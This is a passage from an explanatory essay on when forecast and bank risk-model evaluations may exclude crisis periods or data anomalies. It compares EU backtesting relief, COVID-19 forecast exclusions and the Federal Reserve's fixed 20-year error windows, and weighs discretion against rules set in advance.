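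None of these indicators triggers relief automatically. The European Commission explains that a fixed and complete list of indicators would not be appropriate because every crisis has unique features. It adds that a jump in volatility may not be enough by itself. Once the EBA makes its finding, that finding applies to every 250-day test period that contains the stress, so a single month of turmoil could affect test results for about 13 months.

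The standing rule gives the first decision to the EBA, whereas Article 500c left it to the individual bank's supervisor. The EBA has to judge the market as a whole, so it can't declare an emergency to improve one bank's record. However, the second condition still requires a judgment about whether the results reflect deficiencies in the models or the events themselves.

### Data anomalies and fixed windows

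Epidemic forecasters more often exclude weeks because the recorded outcome is wrong. The US COVID-19 Forecast Hub gathered predictions from more than 90 research groups, according to *Evaluation of individual and ensemble probabilistic forecasts of COVID-19 mortality*. With so many competitors, evaluators need to exclude the same weeks for every group. The exclusions can also be extensive. Bosse and colleagues removed 13% of observations from the European data.

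How an evaluator identifies anomalies can affect which models score well. Suppose a health agency adds 500 old deaths to one week's count. If the evaluator excludes the week because the agency announced the backlog, the decision does not depend on how surprising the count was. Excluding every week whose count is far above those around it would also remove some real surges, which would favor models that never predict surges. Bosse and colleagues also removed wildly wrong forecasts. This is a different kind of exclusion because it depends on the forecaster's mistake, even when the data are correct.

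Official forecasters can avoid deciding whether a period is too exceptional to count by using a window of fixed length. The US Federal Reserve publishes error ranges with its economic projections, based on the root mean squared error of private and government forecasts over the previous 20 years. The ranges published in 2024 therefore reflected errors from both the financial crisis and 2020.

A fixed window still excludes a crisis eventually. If forecasts miss by 1 point in 19 years of a 20-year window and by 5 points in the other year, the root mean squared error is 1.48 points. It stays near that level while the bad year is in the window and falls to 1 when that year drops out. The published uncertainty then falls by a third, although the economy may be no safer than a year earlier.

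### Rules and discretion

The table compares four of these rules.

| Rule | Set in advance? | Who applies it? | What triggers it? | Does it require the full result? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Relief for risk models, 2020 | Only for exceedances after June 2020 | The supervisor, bank by bank | An exceedance not blamed on the model | No |
| Relief for the leverage ratio, 2020 | No, adopted during the crisis | The supervisor declares it and the bank chooses whether to use it | Exceptional circumstances, publicly declared | Yes |
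| Standing rule for risk models, 2025 | The criteria are, the decision isn't | The EBA, then the supervisor | Market-wide stress that makes tests unrepresentative | No |
| Federal Reserve error ranges | Yes | Staff, by formula | A year's age | Every year in the window counts |

The argument for judgement is that nobody can list future crises in advance. A rule written after 2008 might have been based on bank failures and would then have missed a pandemic. A rule based on volatility would not have picked up the new bidding rules in Shanghai's licence-plate auctions. Someone who knows about such events can take them into account. A numerical threshold is also arbitrary at its edge, because one month can count in full while a nearly identical one is excluded.

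The objection is that the people who know the most often have an interest in the answer. Banks have a reason to request relief for exceedances, but none to ask a supervisor to disregard a calm year that made their models look good. Supervisors may want banks to keep lending. Researchers want their methods to succeed, and self-interest can affect the choice unconsciously. Liu and Vasnev may have had good reasons for leaving out the pandemic but not the financial crisis, but readers would trust those reasons more if someone had written them down before 2020.

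A rule written in advance to exclude any month beyond a certain size restrains the analyst, but it also means forecasters know from the start that they can safely ignore such months. The standing EU rule has some of this weakness, since banks now know roughly how much volatility might excuse them. The condition about deficiencies counteracts this weakness only if supervisors enforce it.

A rule based on an outside cause avoids both problems when someone can establish the cause without looking at the outcome or the scores, as with a change of auction rules or an announced backlog of deaths. Market crashes rarely qualify, because researchers usually identify them by the extreme outcome. In such cases a researcher could ask a colleague who has not seen the scores to decide which months count. This gives limited protection, because most forecasters already know that a model with thin tails will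 do badly in a crash.

Publishing the results both with and without the month limits the damage from a self-interested choice and requires little more than an extra column. It works less well where the result has direct consequences. A bank has only one capital requirement, for example, so its supervisor still has to decide whether the exceedances count.
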